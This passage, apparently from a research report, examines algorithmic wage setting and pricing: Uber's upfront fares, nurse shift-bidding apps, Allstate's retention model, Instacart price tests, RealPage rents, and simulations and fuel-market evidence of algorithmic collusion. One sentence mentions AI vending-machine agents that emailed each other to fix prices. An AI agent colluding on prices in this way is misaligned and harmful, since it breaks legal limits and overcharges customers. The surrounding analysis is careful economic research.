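People can also have good alternatives without knowing it. In the German survey by Jäger and colleagues described earlier, employees expected only about a tenth of the pay change that their former coworkers had experienced. The median answer was no change, and 80 percent of answers fell between a 15 percent loss and a 12 percent gain.

Coworkers may be an imperfect guide to what an employee could earn elsewhere, since the people who lose their jobs can differ from those who stay. The researchers therefore also used machine learning to predict that pay for each employee from a wider set of characteristics, and got nearly the same result.

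Workers in low-paying firms lose the most by underestimating what they could earn elsewhere. In firms about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking, workers underestimated their pay elsewhere by about 10 percentage points. Jäger and colleagues calculate that correcting this belief would raise departures from those firms by 2.6 percentage points, or 11 percent, assuming people would act on the intentions they stated in the online experiment.

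### Having power and using it

The elasticity of labor supply to an employer determines how far it could profitably push pay down, but many employers don't go that far. A minimum wage may stop them, and large firms often set one wage for a job across many local labor markets, even when workers in some of those markets have far fewer alternatives.

Comparisons with coworkers can also limit an employer's power over pay. Dube, Giuliano and Leonard found that the chance of a worker quitting a large US retailer depended only weakly on pay at other firms but strongly on the pay of close coworkers. A worker who would accept low pay for everyone may therefore leave if only their own pay is low. This makes personalized pay riskier for employers than the usual elasticities suggest, unless workers can't see what others earn. Breza and colleagues found that people in Indian villages were willing to accept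 lower wages in private than in public.

Employers' habits can change, too. Acemoglu and colleagues studied companies that hired managers with business degrees. Wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, but productivity stayed the same. Caldwell and colleagues infer that the companies already had the power to pay less but earlier managers had chosen not to use it. Software that maximizes profit could have the same effect, since it would use that power unless someone designed it not to.

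Some evidence also counts against the simple theory. *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages* (Faia, Lochner and Schoefer, 2026) tests it using Germany's introduction of a high minimum wage in 2015. If low pay reflects employers' power, the minimum wage should have reduced markdowns by an amount the theory predicts. Measured markdowns moved by only 0 to 25 percent of that amount. Most of what economists measure as a markdown may have causes other than employers' power, or they may measure it badly. The minimum wage may also have left many firms short of workers, or the standard model may be incomplete.

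Employers can therefore pay many workers less than their work is worth, and the gap can probably be larger for women, immigrants and people who can't travel far. These studies measured how workers respond to pay, but none observed software finding the workers with the fewest options and offering them less.

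## Pay set by algorithm

Ride-hailing companies are an obvious place to look for software that pays people less because they have few alternatives. They make each driver many offers, record every answer and can change an offer within seconds. Campaigners and some researchers believe that Uber already uses this information to work out how little each driver will accept, but Uber denies it.

Some claims about pay algorithms are better supported than others. In the table below, "shown" means that records or direct observation establish the claim, "consistent" means that the evidence fits both the claim and another explanation, and "alleged" means that the claim rests mainly on the word of the people making it.

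| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Uber replaced posted rates with a separate offer for each trip | Shown |
| Uber's share of the fare varies widely between trips | Shown |
| Two drivers can see different pay for what looks like the same trip | Shown |
| Nurses on some apps win shifts by bidding down their own pay | Shown |
| Uber's new system reduced drivers' earnings | Consistent |
| Uber offers less to drivers who seldom refuse | Consistent |
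| Ordinary employers use software that sets individual workers' pay | Consistent |
| The new system costs the average affected UK driver £5,300 a year | Alleged |
| Nursing apps use data on nurses' debts to set offers | Alleged |

### From posted rates to separate offers

When Uber started in Britain, the fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, first 20 percent and later 25. At the later rate, a driver received £15 of a £20 fare. Uber could send some drivers better trips than others, but everyone earned the same pay for the same trip under the formula.

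In 2021 Uber introduced Upfront Fares in some US cities. Drivers now see the pay, the pickup point and the destination before they accept a trip, and Uber no longer posts rates per mile and minute. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that the system had reached 24 cities. Uber listed some of the factors behind each offer, including base fares, the expected length of the trip, demand at the destination and surge pricing. Its spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the list was complete.

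Drivers had wanted to see the destination in advance, and some welcomed the change. Others found they earned less. Sam Vance, a driver in Columbus, Ohio, showed The Markup a 20.9-mile trip for which the passenger paid $30 and he received $14. At his previous average of about $1 per mile, he would have expected about $21. Uber said that his trips were not necessarily representative and that it had seen no effect on earnings in cities that had used the system for more than six months.

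Uber introduced a similar system in London in February 2023. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that the system lets Uber change what passengers pay without changing what drivers receive, and vice versa. Under the earlier fixed commission, Uber could not charge a passenger more without also paying the driver more.

Uber also knows a lot about the driver when it makes an offer. British drivers who used data protection law to request their records typically got 40 to 45 files each, covering their trips, their payments and how often they accepted work. Because Uber makes a separate offer for each trip, this data is enough for it to run the learning loop described earlier, but having the data doesn't show that Uber uses it to set pay.

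### Dubal's fieldwork

Veena Dubal, a law professor and anthropologist at the University of California, Irvine, popularized the term "algorithmic wage discrimination". Her paper *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) defines it as paying individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data on location, behavior, demand, supply or other factors. She includes decisions about who gets which job, because those also affect hourly pay. She argues that the practice lets firms pay workers to behave as the firms want, and she says this pay may be as little as the system predicts workers will accept.

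Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination covers much more than exploiting poor outside options. It could include a driver earning extra because a concert has just ended nearby, even if the software ignores who the driver is. Evidence of such discrimination is therefore not enough to show that a firm pays people less because they lack better options.

Dubal based her account on several years of ethnographic research among on-demand workers who were organizing for better conditions. By spending long periods with workers, ethnographers can learn how unpredictable pay affects their lives and how they respond to it. She found that drivers resented unequal pay for similar work and that it left them wondering what others had figured out. But drivers see only the offers they receive, so talking to them can't reveal how the software produced those offers. Workers who join a campaign may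 also have had worse experiences than those who don't.

One of the interviews shows how hard it is to tell from a driver's earnings whether an algorithm has targeted her. In Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón describe Nicole, who drove for Lyft on Saturday mornings until she had earned the $200 she needed for a higher mortgage payment. Her daily earnings fell by as much as $50 within two months and by another $50 over the following year, so she began working Sundays too. If Lyft had learned that Nicole would keep driving until she reached a target, it could have made her work longer by paying her less. But her earnings would also have fallen if Lyft had cut everyone's pay, or if more people had started driving on Saturdays.

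### Phones on the same table

Some drivers have tried to rule out such explanations by comparing offers side by side. WFDD (2023), a US public radio station, carried a report on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one brother was offered slightly more. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber’s Black Box Fare System* describes similar tests, on both Uber and Lyft, in which drivers put their phones on one table and saw different pay for the same rides. Gardner and Quigley recount that Eric Gardner, of the media organization More Perfect Union, ran a test with seven drivers in 2024 and got the same result, which Uber disputed.

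These tests show that pay can differ between drivers in almost the same place at almost the same time, but not why. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) offers some possible reasons, although Uber was mainly defending the prices it charges passengers. Prices can change from one second to the next. GPS can place two phones on the same table at different points, and part of a driver's pay depends on the distance to the pickup. A burst of requests during a test can also look like a rise in demand.

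Uber may also vary some offers at random. *FairFare* (2025), a study based on ride records that US drivers shared, notes that Uber acknowledges on its website that it tests prices but doesn't describe how. Random testing would explain why two drivers see different pay even if Uber used no personal data. But it would also produce the varied offers that a system needs to learn who accepts less, so finding random tests would not rule out personalization.

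Repeating the comparison many times would help show whether timing, GPS errors or random tests cause the differences. If they do, each driver should get the better offer about equally often. They would be a much less likely explanation if one driver kept getting the worse offer.

### What drivers' records show

Binns and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, studied over 1.5 million UK trips between 2016 and 2024. The records came from 258 drivers who had obtained them through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers. The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways, because Uber pays drivers only from when they set off to collect a passenger, while a UK employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting for a job. These are the averages for the year before and the year after dynamic pricing, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel:

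| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of working time for which Uber paid drivers. That share fell from about 60 to 53 percent. Longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay, and lower pay per paid hour accounts for about a fifth. Drivers who helped design the study blamed the waits on Uber recruiting too many people. Since Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, extra drivers cost it little, and passengers get a car sooner. Recruiting too many drivers could reduce all drivers' earnings even without personalized offers.

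The clearest change was in how Uber and its drivers split the fare. Uber's average share stayed at 25 percent, but its median share rose to 29 percent. On some trips it kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, which raised its income without raising its average share. For example, if one passenger pays £10 and another £40, taking 25 percent of each fare gives Uber £12.50. Taking 10 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second gives it £17, and the average share is still 25 percent.

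Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber kept £11.70, before its other costs, for each hour a driver spent on trips, up 38 percent from £8.47. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, so the new system may not explain the whole increase.

Of the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups did not clearly differ in hours or experience. Drivers who did better tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, whereas one would expect them to accept fewer if Uber were simply cutting the pay of people who seldom refuse.

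The researchers also tested whether drivers could still predict what a trip would pay. They trained a model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day, and applied it to later years. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average, so drivers' old rules of thumb had probably stopped working. But a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well.

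Trip details explained 86 percent of the variation in pay within 2022 and within 2023, and 89 percent within 2024. If Uber had begun to personalize pay, giving drivers very different amounts for the same trip, that share should have fallen. A modest difference could still go unnoticed because trips vary so much in length. Paying half the drivers 10 percent less would probably lower the share by only about a percentage point.

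Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than other drivers had.

### Comparing drivers before and after the switch

Kala's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* studies Uber's move to algorithmic pay in 2022. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in earnings among drivers who switched with the change among those who hadn't. Researchers need the second group to separate the effect of the pay system from the effects of other changes at the time. If, for example, average pay per trip fell by $1 for drivers who switched and by 20 cents for the others over the same months, the estimated effect would be a fall of 80 cents. Drivers came under the new system at different times, so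 those who switched late can serve as a comparison for those who switched early. The method assumes that earnings in both groups would have followed the same trend without the switch.

Kala's public seminar abstract gives the direction of her findings but not their size. Algorithmic pay lowered average earnings per trip, made pay more personalized and increased inequality between drivers. It also shortened the wait between trips and reduced passengers' fares. Drivers who rejected fewer trips lost more earnings. Kala describes this as consistent with Uber learning drivers' reservation wages from their past decisions.

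That is what the earlier wage examples would predict, but drivers' choices could produce the same pattern. Suppose every driver gets the same mix of offers, a third each at $6, $10 and $14. A driver who accepts everything averages $10 per trip, and one who refuses the $6 offers averages $12. Before upfront fares, most drivers couldn't see the pay or destination until they had accepted, so they had less chance to be choosy. Upfront fares would then have helped drivers who refuse bad trips, even if Uber treated everyone alike. Comparing the offers drivers receive, including those they refuse, would help distinguish the two explanations.

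Kala found shorter waits and lower fares, while Binns and colleagues found longer waits and higher fares. Kala's results are better evidence of what the pay system itself did because she had a comparison group. Uber could have matched drivers to passengers more efficiently while also recruiting so many drivers in Britain that waits there grew.

Their findings about drivers who seldom refuse are easier to reconcile, because Kala measured earnings per trip, while Binns and colleagues measured earnings per hour. In the Hong Kong simulation described earlier, couriers with low reservation wages got worse rates but more work, so they earned more per hour. Drivers who accept almost every offer could likewise earn less per trip but spend less time waiting.

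The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, goes further than either study, stating that dynamic pay works by "continually probing what rates workers will accept". It cites the study by Binns and colleagues as the most comprehensive UK evidence on dynamic pay. That study measured pay, waiting and Uber's share of fares, but did not test whether Uber was probing for the lowest rate drivers would accept.

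In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the consultancy Oxera, which the group commissioned, estimated average losses of £5,300 a year for affected UK drivers since 2021 and €7,500 a year for affected Dutch drivers since 2022. Even if the court accepts these averages, they would not show that Uber paid less to drivers with fewer alternatives.

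### What Uber denies

Uber issued its most direct denial in January 2023, in response to a draft of Dubal's article. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*, the company said it does not tailor fares to the lowest fare each driver might accept, and that it ignores a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings and past trips when calculating fares. If that is true and still holds, Kala's pattern must have another cause.

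Some of Uber's later promises are narrower, covering what customers pay but not what drivers earn. In its June 2026 comment, the company said that users' behavior does not affect rider prices. Its *Pricing Principles* likewise rules out using personal data to personalize prices "for individual consumers".

In February 2024 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company wanted to target trips to drivers based on their preferences or behavior, offering "the right trip, at the right price, to the right driver". Worker Info Exchange called this an admission that Uber personalizes pay. Uber replied that he meant drivers' preferences, such as for long trips or airport runs, not individual prices.

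Uber could be telling the truth about fares and still pay drivers according to their alternatives, because it also decides who gets which trip. Suppose any driver would get $30 for an airport trip and $12 for a suburban trip that takes just as long. If Uber sends the airport trips to drivers who would refuse the suburban ones, and the suburban trips to drivers who accept anything, the second group earns less even though no fare depends on the driver. An outsider would find it hard to tell this apart from sending airport trips to drivers who prefer them.

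The slides for *Driving the Drivers*, a study of ride-hailing, describe an algorithm that favored drivers with certain work schedules. Those drivers earned 8 percent more per hour than the others. The researchers estimate that without this preference the platform's revenue would fall by 12 percent and drivers as a group would be better off. A platform can therefore gain from treating drivers unequally even if it doesn't estimate anyone's reservation wage.

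Uber also disputes how much of the fare it keeps. In spring 2026, tests by the US consumer organization Consumer Reports put Uber and Lyft's share at between 43 and 49.5 percent (Consumer Reports, 2026). *FairFare* found 30 percent across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. Uber says its US share is around 20 percent after insurance costs, and that Consumer Reports inflated its figure by placing drivers next to their passengers, which reduced the drivers' pay for reaching the pickup.

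Insurance may explain much of the gap between what passengers pay and what drivers receive. Uber says insurance accounts for 31 percent of the average fare in California. If Uber kept another 20 percent, the driver would get only about half of what the passenger paid. But even if Uber took a very large share, that wouldn't be evidence of personalized pay, since it could take the same share from every driver.

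Outsiders can't easily check what Uber says about its formula. Amos Toh, then a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told The Markup in 2022 that a system like Uber's could learn the lowest rate a driver would take. He said there was no evidence that Uber was doing this, but that secrecy made it impossible to verify. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber had to explain to drivers which factors it used to set fares and how it weighted them.

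### Nurses who bid for shifts

Some nursing apps ask workers to compete on pay, so they don't need to infer reservation wages. Wells and Ustek Spilda (2024), in *Uber for Nursing*, interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who found shifts through apps such as ShiftKey, Clipboard Health, CareRev and ShiftMed. On ShiftKey, workers bid against each other by stating the lowest hourly rate they would accept for a shift. Ashley, a nursing assistant in rural Pennsylvania, described repeatedly lowering her rate to win. Screenshots of the apps confirm that bidding is part of the design.

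How far a nurse's pay falls depends less on her own need than on whether someone equally desperate wants the same shift. If nurses could see each other's bids, a nurse who would work for $18 an hour could win a shift at just under $24 against a single rival who wanted at least $24. If a second rival would accept $19, she would have to bid just under $19. If bids were hidden, fear of losing the shift could lead her to bid even less.

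Wells and Ustek Spilda also report that the same app can pay two nurses different amounts for work at the same hospital at the same hour. This could happen without the app building a profile of each nurse. Bidding alone would cause it, since workers ask for different rates, and timing could too, if a hospital raises the pay for a shift it is struggling to fill.

Advertised rates on the apps averaged $22 an hour for nursing assistants in the study, compared with $18.33 for employed assistants nationally, and $59 for nurses, compared with $45.42. But most of these apps classify workers as self-employed, so the workers pay for things an employer would normally cover and get no paid sick leave. Wells and Ustek Spilda estimate that Ashley's $23 an hour was worth roughly $13 after costs. ShiftKey's fees of about $6 per shift explain less than a dollar an hour of that difference over an eight-hour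 shift. The other costs they describe include unpaid time spent bidding and managing her profile.

Wells and Ustek Spilda write that these apps "may" set a nurse's pay using what she accepted before, how often she bids, or how much credit card or other debt she might have. An app that runs bidding must have the first two kinds of information. They cite no document, company statement or test to support the claim about debt. Their sentence follows a reference to Dubal's definition of algorithmic wage discrimination, which doesn't mention debt. Interviews with nurses and screenshots of their phones couldn't reveal whether an app had bought credit data, so the claim about debt remains a suspicion.

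Bidding also makes debt data less necessary. A nurse with a large credit card bill has more reason to ask for a low rate, so the app can end up paying her less even without data on her debt.

### Software for ordinary employers

To see whether similar pay systems are spreading beyond gig work, Dubal and Negrón reviewed 500 companies that sell machine-learning products for managing workers. In this audit for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a US research organization, they considered 20 companies' products highly likely to produce what they call surveillance pay. Five of these companies specialize in customer service, four in health care, one in delivery and one in manufacturing. The other nine sell across industries. Sixteen of the 20 connect their products to payroll or human resources systems.

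Dubal and Negrón distinguish software that sets a company's pay bands and bonus rules from software that calculates what an individual earns. The second kind might track a call-center worker's conversations and adjust a bonus based on the results. Most of the products did not show workers the data or reasoning behind their pay, and only a few let them contest a decision.

The audit assessed what products can do, and did not observe anyone's pay. For some vendors, Equitable Growth reports only that the researchers "suspect" customers use the product in decisions about pay. The audit names Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the employers using tools from these vendors, but a company can score its customer calls without changing anyone's wages. A connection to payroll may only pass on the hours someone worked. The researchers counted vendors, so their figure of 20 out of 500 doesn't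 measure the share of employers or workers affected.

Many of the products also reward performance, which is different from paying people according to their alternatives. A productivity bonus can be erratic or unfair, but a fast worker with no other job to go to still gets it. To pay that worker less for lacking alternatives, the software would need to predict who would stay after a pay cut. Uber can learn this from the many offers it makes to each driver. An employer that reviews salaries once a year sees only one response per worker per year, so it would have to rely much more on what similar workers had done.

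## Food, rent, insurance and fuel

A price can depend on what a buyer costs to serve, what the product is worth to them, or how poor their alternatives are. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because sellers seldom reveal their costs. Car insurance is a partial exception, because US insurers file their pricing plans with state regulators. One filing listed, for each customer, the price the insurer thought their risk justified and the price it proposed to charge.

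### Allstate's retention model

A retention model predicts whether a customer will stay after a price change. An insurer fits the model to past renewals and can then use it to decide whose premium to raise, a practice insurers call "price optimization". In a 2013 survey of 73 executives and pricing specialists at large North American insurers, 45 percent were using it and another 29 percent planned to. Yet most US states forbid insurers to charge people different rates for reasons unrelated to risk.

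The Markup (2020) worked with Consumer Reports to analyze a plan that Allstate, a large US insurer, had filed in Maryland in 2013. The filing covered 92,792 policies and gave three six-month premiums for each: the customer's current premium, the premium calculated by a new risk model, and the premium Allstate proposed to charge. Allstate said that moving everyone straight to the new risk price would drive some customers away. It planned to move them gradually, at a speed that depended partly on its retention models.

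Those models used dozens of inputs, including the customer's age, payment method, number of past renewals, current premium and last three premium changes. If a customer has stayed through three increases, the insurer has good evidence about how they will respond to a fourth.

| Proposed change | Share of customers | Change the risk model called for | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut or no change | 52.5% | Median cut of $150 | Median cut of $1.92 |
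| Small increase | 45.5% | Median increase of 21.8% | Up to 5% |
| Large increase | 2.0% | Increase of $381 or more | 9.5% to 20% |

The journalists trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80 percent of the policies to find out what separated the groups. It correctly sorted 99.7 percent of the rest. Among customers due a big increase, the main factor was whether they already paid more than about $1,884, over twice the median premium. The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. For example, two 32-year-old men in the same county were each due an increase of about 22 percent. The one paying $2,617 would have faced an increase of 20 percent, and the one paying $814 an increase of 4.8 percent.

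That label doesn't fit the first man very well. Even after the 20 percent increase, he would have paid about $45 less than his risk price, and the second man would have paid about $138 less than his. Both increases moved the men's prices closer to what Allstate thought they cost to insure.

The customers who were due a cut have a stronger complaint. By Allstate's model, they were overpaying by an average of $218, and the company proposed to cut their premiums by $2.46. One customer, who was paying $6,150 against a risk price of $1,796, would have saved $5.83. Across about 48,700 policies, the withheld cuts come to roughly $10.5 million every six months. Allstate has defended similar plans elsewhere as revenue-neutral. If this one was too, the customers who overpaid were subsidizing those who paid too little.

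These prices clearly departed from cost, but it is less clear that they depended on whether customers lacked alternatives. Allstate told Louisiana's regulator that retention helps it estimate its "competitive position in the marketplace". A retention model gives a high score both to a driver whom every rival would charge more and to one who has never asked for another quote, but only the first has a poor outside option. The plan also barely distinguished among people who were overpaying, since nobody's premium would have fallen by more than half a percent. Because a few simple cutoffs reproduce nearly all the results, the filing doesn't show how much the retention scores contributed.

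Even so, men, people aged 41 to 62 and residents of areas more than 75 percent nonwhite were overrepresented among customers facing large premium increases. Among customers aged 63 or older, 71 percent were due a cut. Their median cut would have been $164 under the risk model and $1.64 under Allstate's proposal.

Maryland rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory, so nobody paid these prices. Allstate called the reporting misleading for that reason, and said the plan aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". But The Markup found a retention model in Allstate's pricing in at least ten other states. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) covers a California case over similar claims, which the parties agreed to mediate. Britain has banned home and car insurers from charging renewing customers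 more than new ones.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, bought the pricing software firm Eversight in 2022. It advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 percent through price experiments on shoppers, who would not know they were taking part.

Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union looked for these experiments in September 2025. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. Volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items to their Instacart carts at the same time, while on a video call or, in one test, in the same room. They sent in screenshots and stopped before paying. Of 437 participants, 193 provided records complete enough to analyze.

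About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total for a whole basket varied by about 7 percent. Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. In Seattle, 8 percent of shoppers saw a total of $114.34, while others saw $119.85 or $123.93 for the same food.

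Groundwork Collaborative calculates that a 7 percent price difference could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. This figure compares a household that always sees the highest prices with one that always sees the lowest. If Instacart assigned people to groups at random and for short periods, as it says, most households would have seen higher prices on some trips and lower prices on others.

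The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or, where they asked about it, previous use of Instacart. This supports Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers at random and used no personal data. But 193 people are too few to rule out small differences, and the researchers did not test whether prices varied with the number of other shops each person could reach.

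Random prices are the exploration step of the learning loop described earlier. During the test, a shopper's alternatives do not affect the price they see. Whether the seller exploits shoppers with poor alternatives depends on how it uses the results.

Suppose a box of cereal costs a grocer $3 and normally sells for $4. The grocer shows a random half of shoppers a price of $4.40 at two of its stores:

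| | Sales lost at $4.40 | Profit per 100 boxes normally sold, at $4 | Profit at $4.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store with a rival across the street | 40% | $100 | $84 |
| Store with no rival nearby | 10% | $100 | $126 |

The grocer will raise the price only at the isolated store. People with few alternatives then pay more, although the grocer has no data about any individual. Everyone else who shops there pays more too, including people who could easily drive to another town.

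In December 2025 Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform. Two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store now see the same prices, but retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. Instacart had told the researchers that only ten retailers took part and that retailers set their own prices. Target denied having any business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and tested how large that charge should be.

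Promotions, which Instacart has kept, are a more direct way to personalize prices. Retailers and brands can target offers by how close a customer is to a competing store, according to Instacart's documentation. If they offer discounts to shoppers near a rival, shoppers without one nearby pay more, as at Staples. The tests did not measure whether sellers do this.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

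Sellers can also worsen terms for all their customers at once by raising prices together. When one shop raises its price by a dollar, customers who would otherwise have turned to it will pay up to a dollar more at its rival. The vending-machine agents described earlier emailed each other to fix prices, but software may be able to raise prices together without exchanging messages.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simulated firms that sold similar products. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning:

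1. Keep a table with a score for each price the firm could charge, given the prices that all firms charged in the last round.
2. Usually charge the price with the highest score, but sometimes try one at random.
3. See how much profit the price earned, and adjust its score to reflect that profit and the prospects for later rounds.
4. Repeat, experimenting less and less.

The algorithms were not programmed to cooperate and had no way to communicate. In a typical experiment, two of them still earned profits about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three algorithms the figure was 64 percent, and with four it was 56 percent.

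High prices alone don't prove collusion, since an algorithm that stops experimenting too soon could get stuck at a high price by accident. So the researchers forced one firm to cut its price. The other firm cut its price as well, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This response makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 per round at the high price. If one of them undercuts the other, it earns 14 once and then 5 for three rounds of low prices, for a total of 29 over four rounds instead of 40.

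The algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on these strategies. A shop that changed its prices ten times a day would take over 230 years. Firms could train their software in a simulation first, but a real rival might behave quite differently from the simulated one.

### Fuel stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017, so researchers could look for the same effect in a real market. As with bread, competition between sellers is the main thing that keeps fuel prices down.

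Stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred the dates from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes came around the time the software was spreading. A station might also adopt software because its profits were already changing, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

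Adopting the software raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained as well.

A 2020 draft by Assad and her coauthors reported that margins rose 9 percent at stations with competitors, and 28 percent where both stations in a two-station market had adopted algorithmic pricing. These figures are widely quoted, but the published version revised the analysis, so they are a poor guide to the final estimates. The published version still finds the same general pattern and extends it to markets with three stations.

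The algorithms may not have learned to collude by themselves. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one developer, a2i Systems. A developer that sells to competing stations might design its product to avoid price wars, because all its customers would benefit. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the fuel study by two of its authors, discusses this possibility as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the developer as the hub and the stations as the spokes. Either way, drivers can no longer get a better price at a nearby station.

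### RealPage and rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to competing landlords. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing and Housing Justice*, the software has drawn on occupancy rates, lease renewals and the rents charged by other landlords who used it. Critics say this lets landlords coordinate without talking to each other.

The price rule shows what landlords could gain. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), from the economists who advised President Biden, puts the elasticity facing a single apartment building at 4.79 and the elasticity of the whole rental market at 1.93. To estimate the elasticity facing a group of landlords who set rents together, the economists draw a straight line between the two figures. If one more tenant costs a landlord $1,000 a month, the most profitable rents are:

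| Share of apartments priced together | Elasticity facing the group | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| One building alone | 4.79 | $1,264 |
| 10 percent | 4.50 | $1,285 |
| 20 percent | 4.22 | $1,311 |
| All | 1.93 | $2,075 |

A small group of landlords can't raise rents much, because tenants can move to buildings outside it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that pricing software costs tenants in buildings that use it $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent. The estimate assumes that the landlords coordinate, so it isn't evidence that they do.

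Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested that assumption with data on US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They estimated how readily tenants switch between buildings, then used this to predict rents if each landlord maximized its own profit and if landlords using the same software maximized their combined profit. The second prediction fit the data better. Assuming that landlords using different software maximized their combined profit did not improve the fit, so the result is harder to attribute to something that affected all modern landlords alike, such as rising demand. They estimate that coordination added $25 a month to rents in about 4.2 million apartments, or nearly $1.3 billion a year.

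That figure is sensitive to the details of the model. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) from the same month put the increase at $53 a month, more than twice as much. Calder-Wang and Kim also caution that the result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

Landlords can also use such software for ordinary reasons. Calder-Wang and Kim found that it made rents respond faster to the market, so tenants paid less in downturns and more in recoveries. Fisher (2025) describes theoretical models in which better forecasts undermine a cartel by showing its members when cutting prices would be most tempting.

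*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (January 2026), questions what the rent increases mean. It points out that pooling data can change rents even if every landlord keeps competing. If the pooled data show a landlord that demand is stronger than it thought, the landlord may raise the rent for that reason alone, without expecting others to follow. The researchers are developing a model to separate this effect from collusion.

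In a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that because a building has a fixed number of apartments, renting one today means giving up the chance to rent it for more next month. A landlord may therefore leave it empty for a while without coordinating with anyone. Calder-Wang and Kim, by contrast, treat higher rents combined with more empty apartments as a sign of coordination. Froeb and colleagues also argue that fixed capacity limits what landlords can gain by coordinating, since a landlord whose building is nearly full already has little reason to undercut neighboring buildings. This limit could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small.

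According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), a court hearing claims against RealPage chose to weigh the alleged scheme's effects rather than treat it as ordinary price-fixing, which is automatically illegal. The court did so partly because landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not left every decision to the software. McQuade (2025) argues that current antitrust law doesn't deal adequately with such schemes and that new legislation is needed.

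In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle a separate lawsuit by the US Justice Department, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The settlement bars its software from using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, but RealPage may train its models on such data once it is a year old. RealPage must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. Landlords can still use software that learns from their own records and public listings, so the settlement would not prevent the kind of collusion that Calvano and colleagues simulated.

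None of these studies tested whether the software set higher rents for tenants who would struggle to move. A landlord would have reason to charge them more at renewal. If moving costs a tenant $2,400, they lose nothing by staying another year at $200 a month more than a similar apartment elsewhere. But when landlords raise rents together, people who could easily move also pay more, because similar apartments have gone up too.

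### Phone batteries and ride fares

The claim that Uber charges more when a rider's phone is about to die goes back to a 2016 interview with Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research. The Independent's *Uber knows when your phone is running out of battery* quotes him as calling battery level one of the strongest predictors of whether riders would accept surge prices, the higher fares Uber charges at busy times. He added, "We absolutely don't use that to push you a higher surge price." WAMC's *This Is Your Brain on Uber* (2016) explains that the app needs the battery level to determine when to switch to a power-saving mode.

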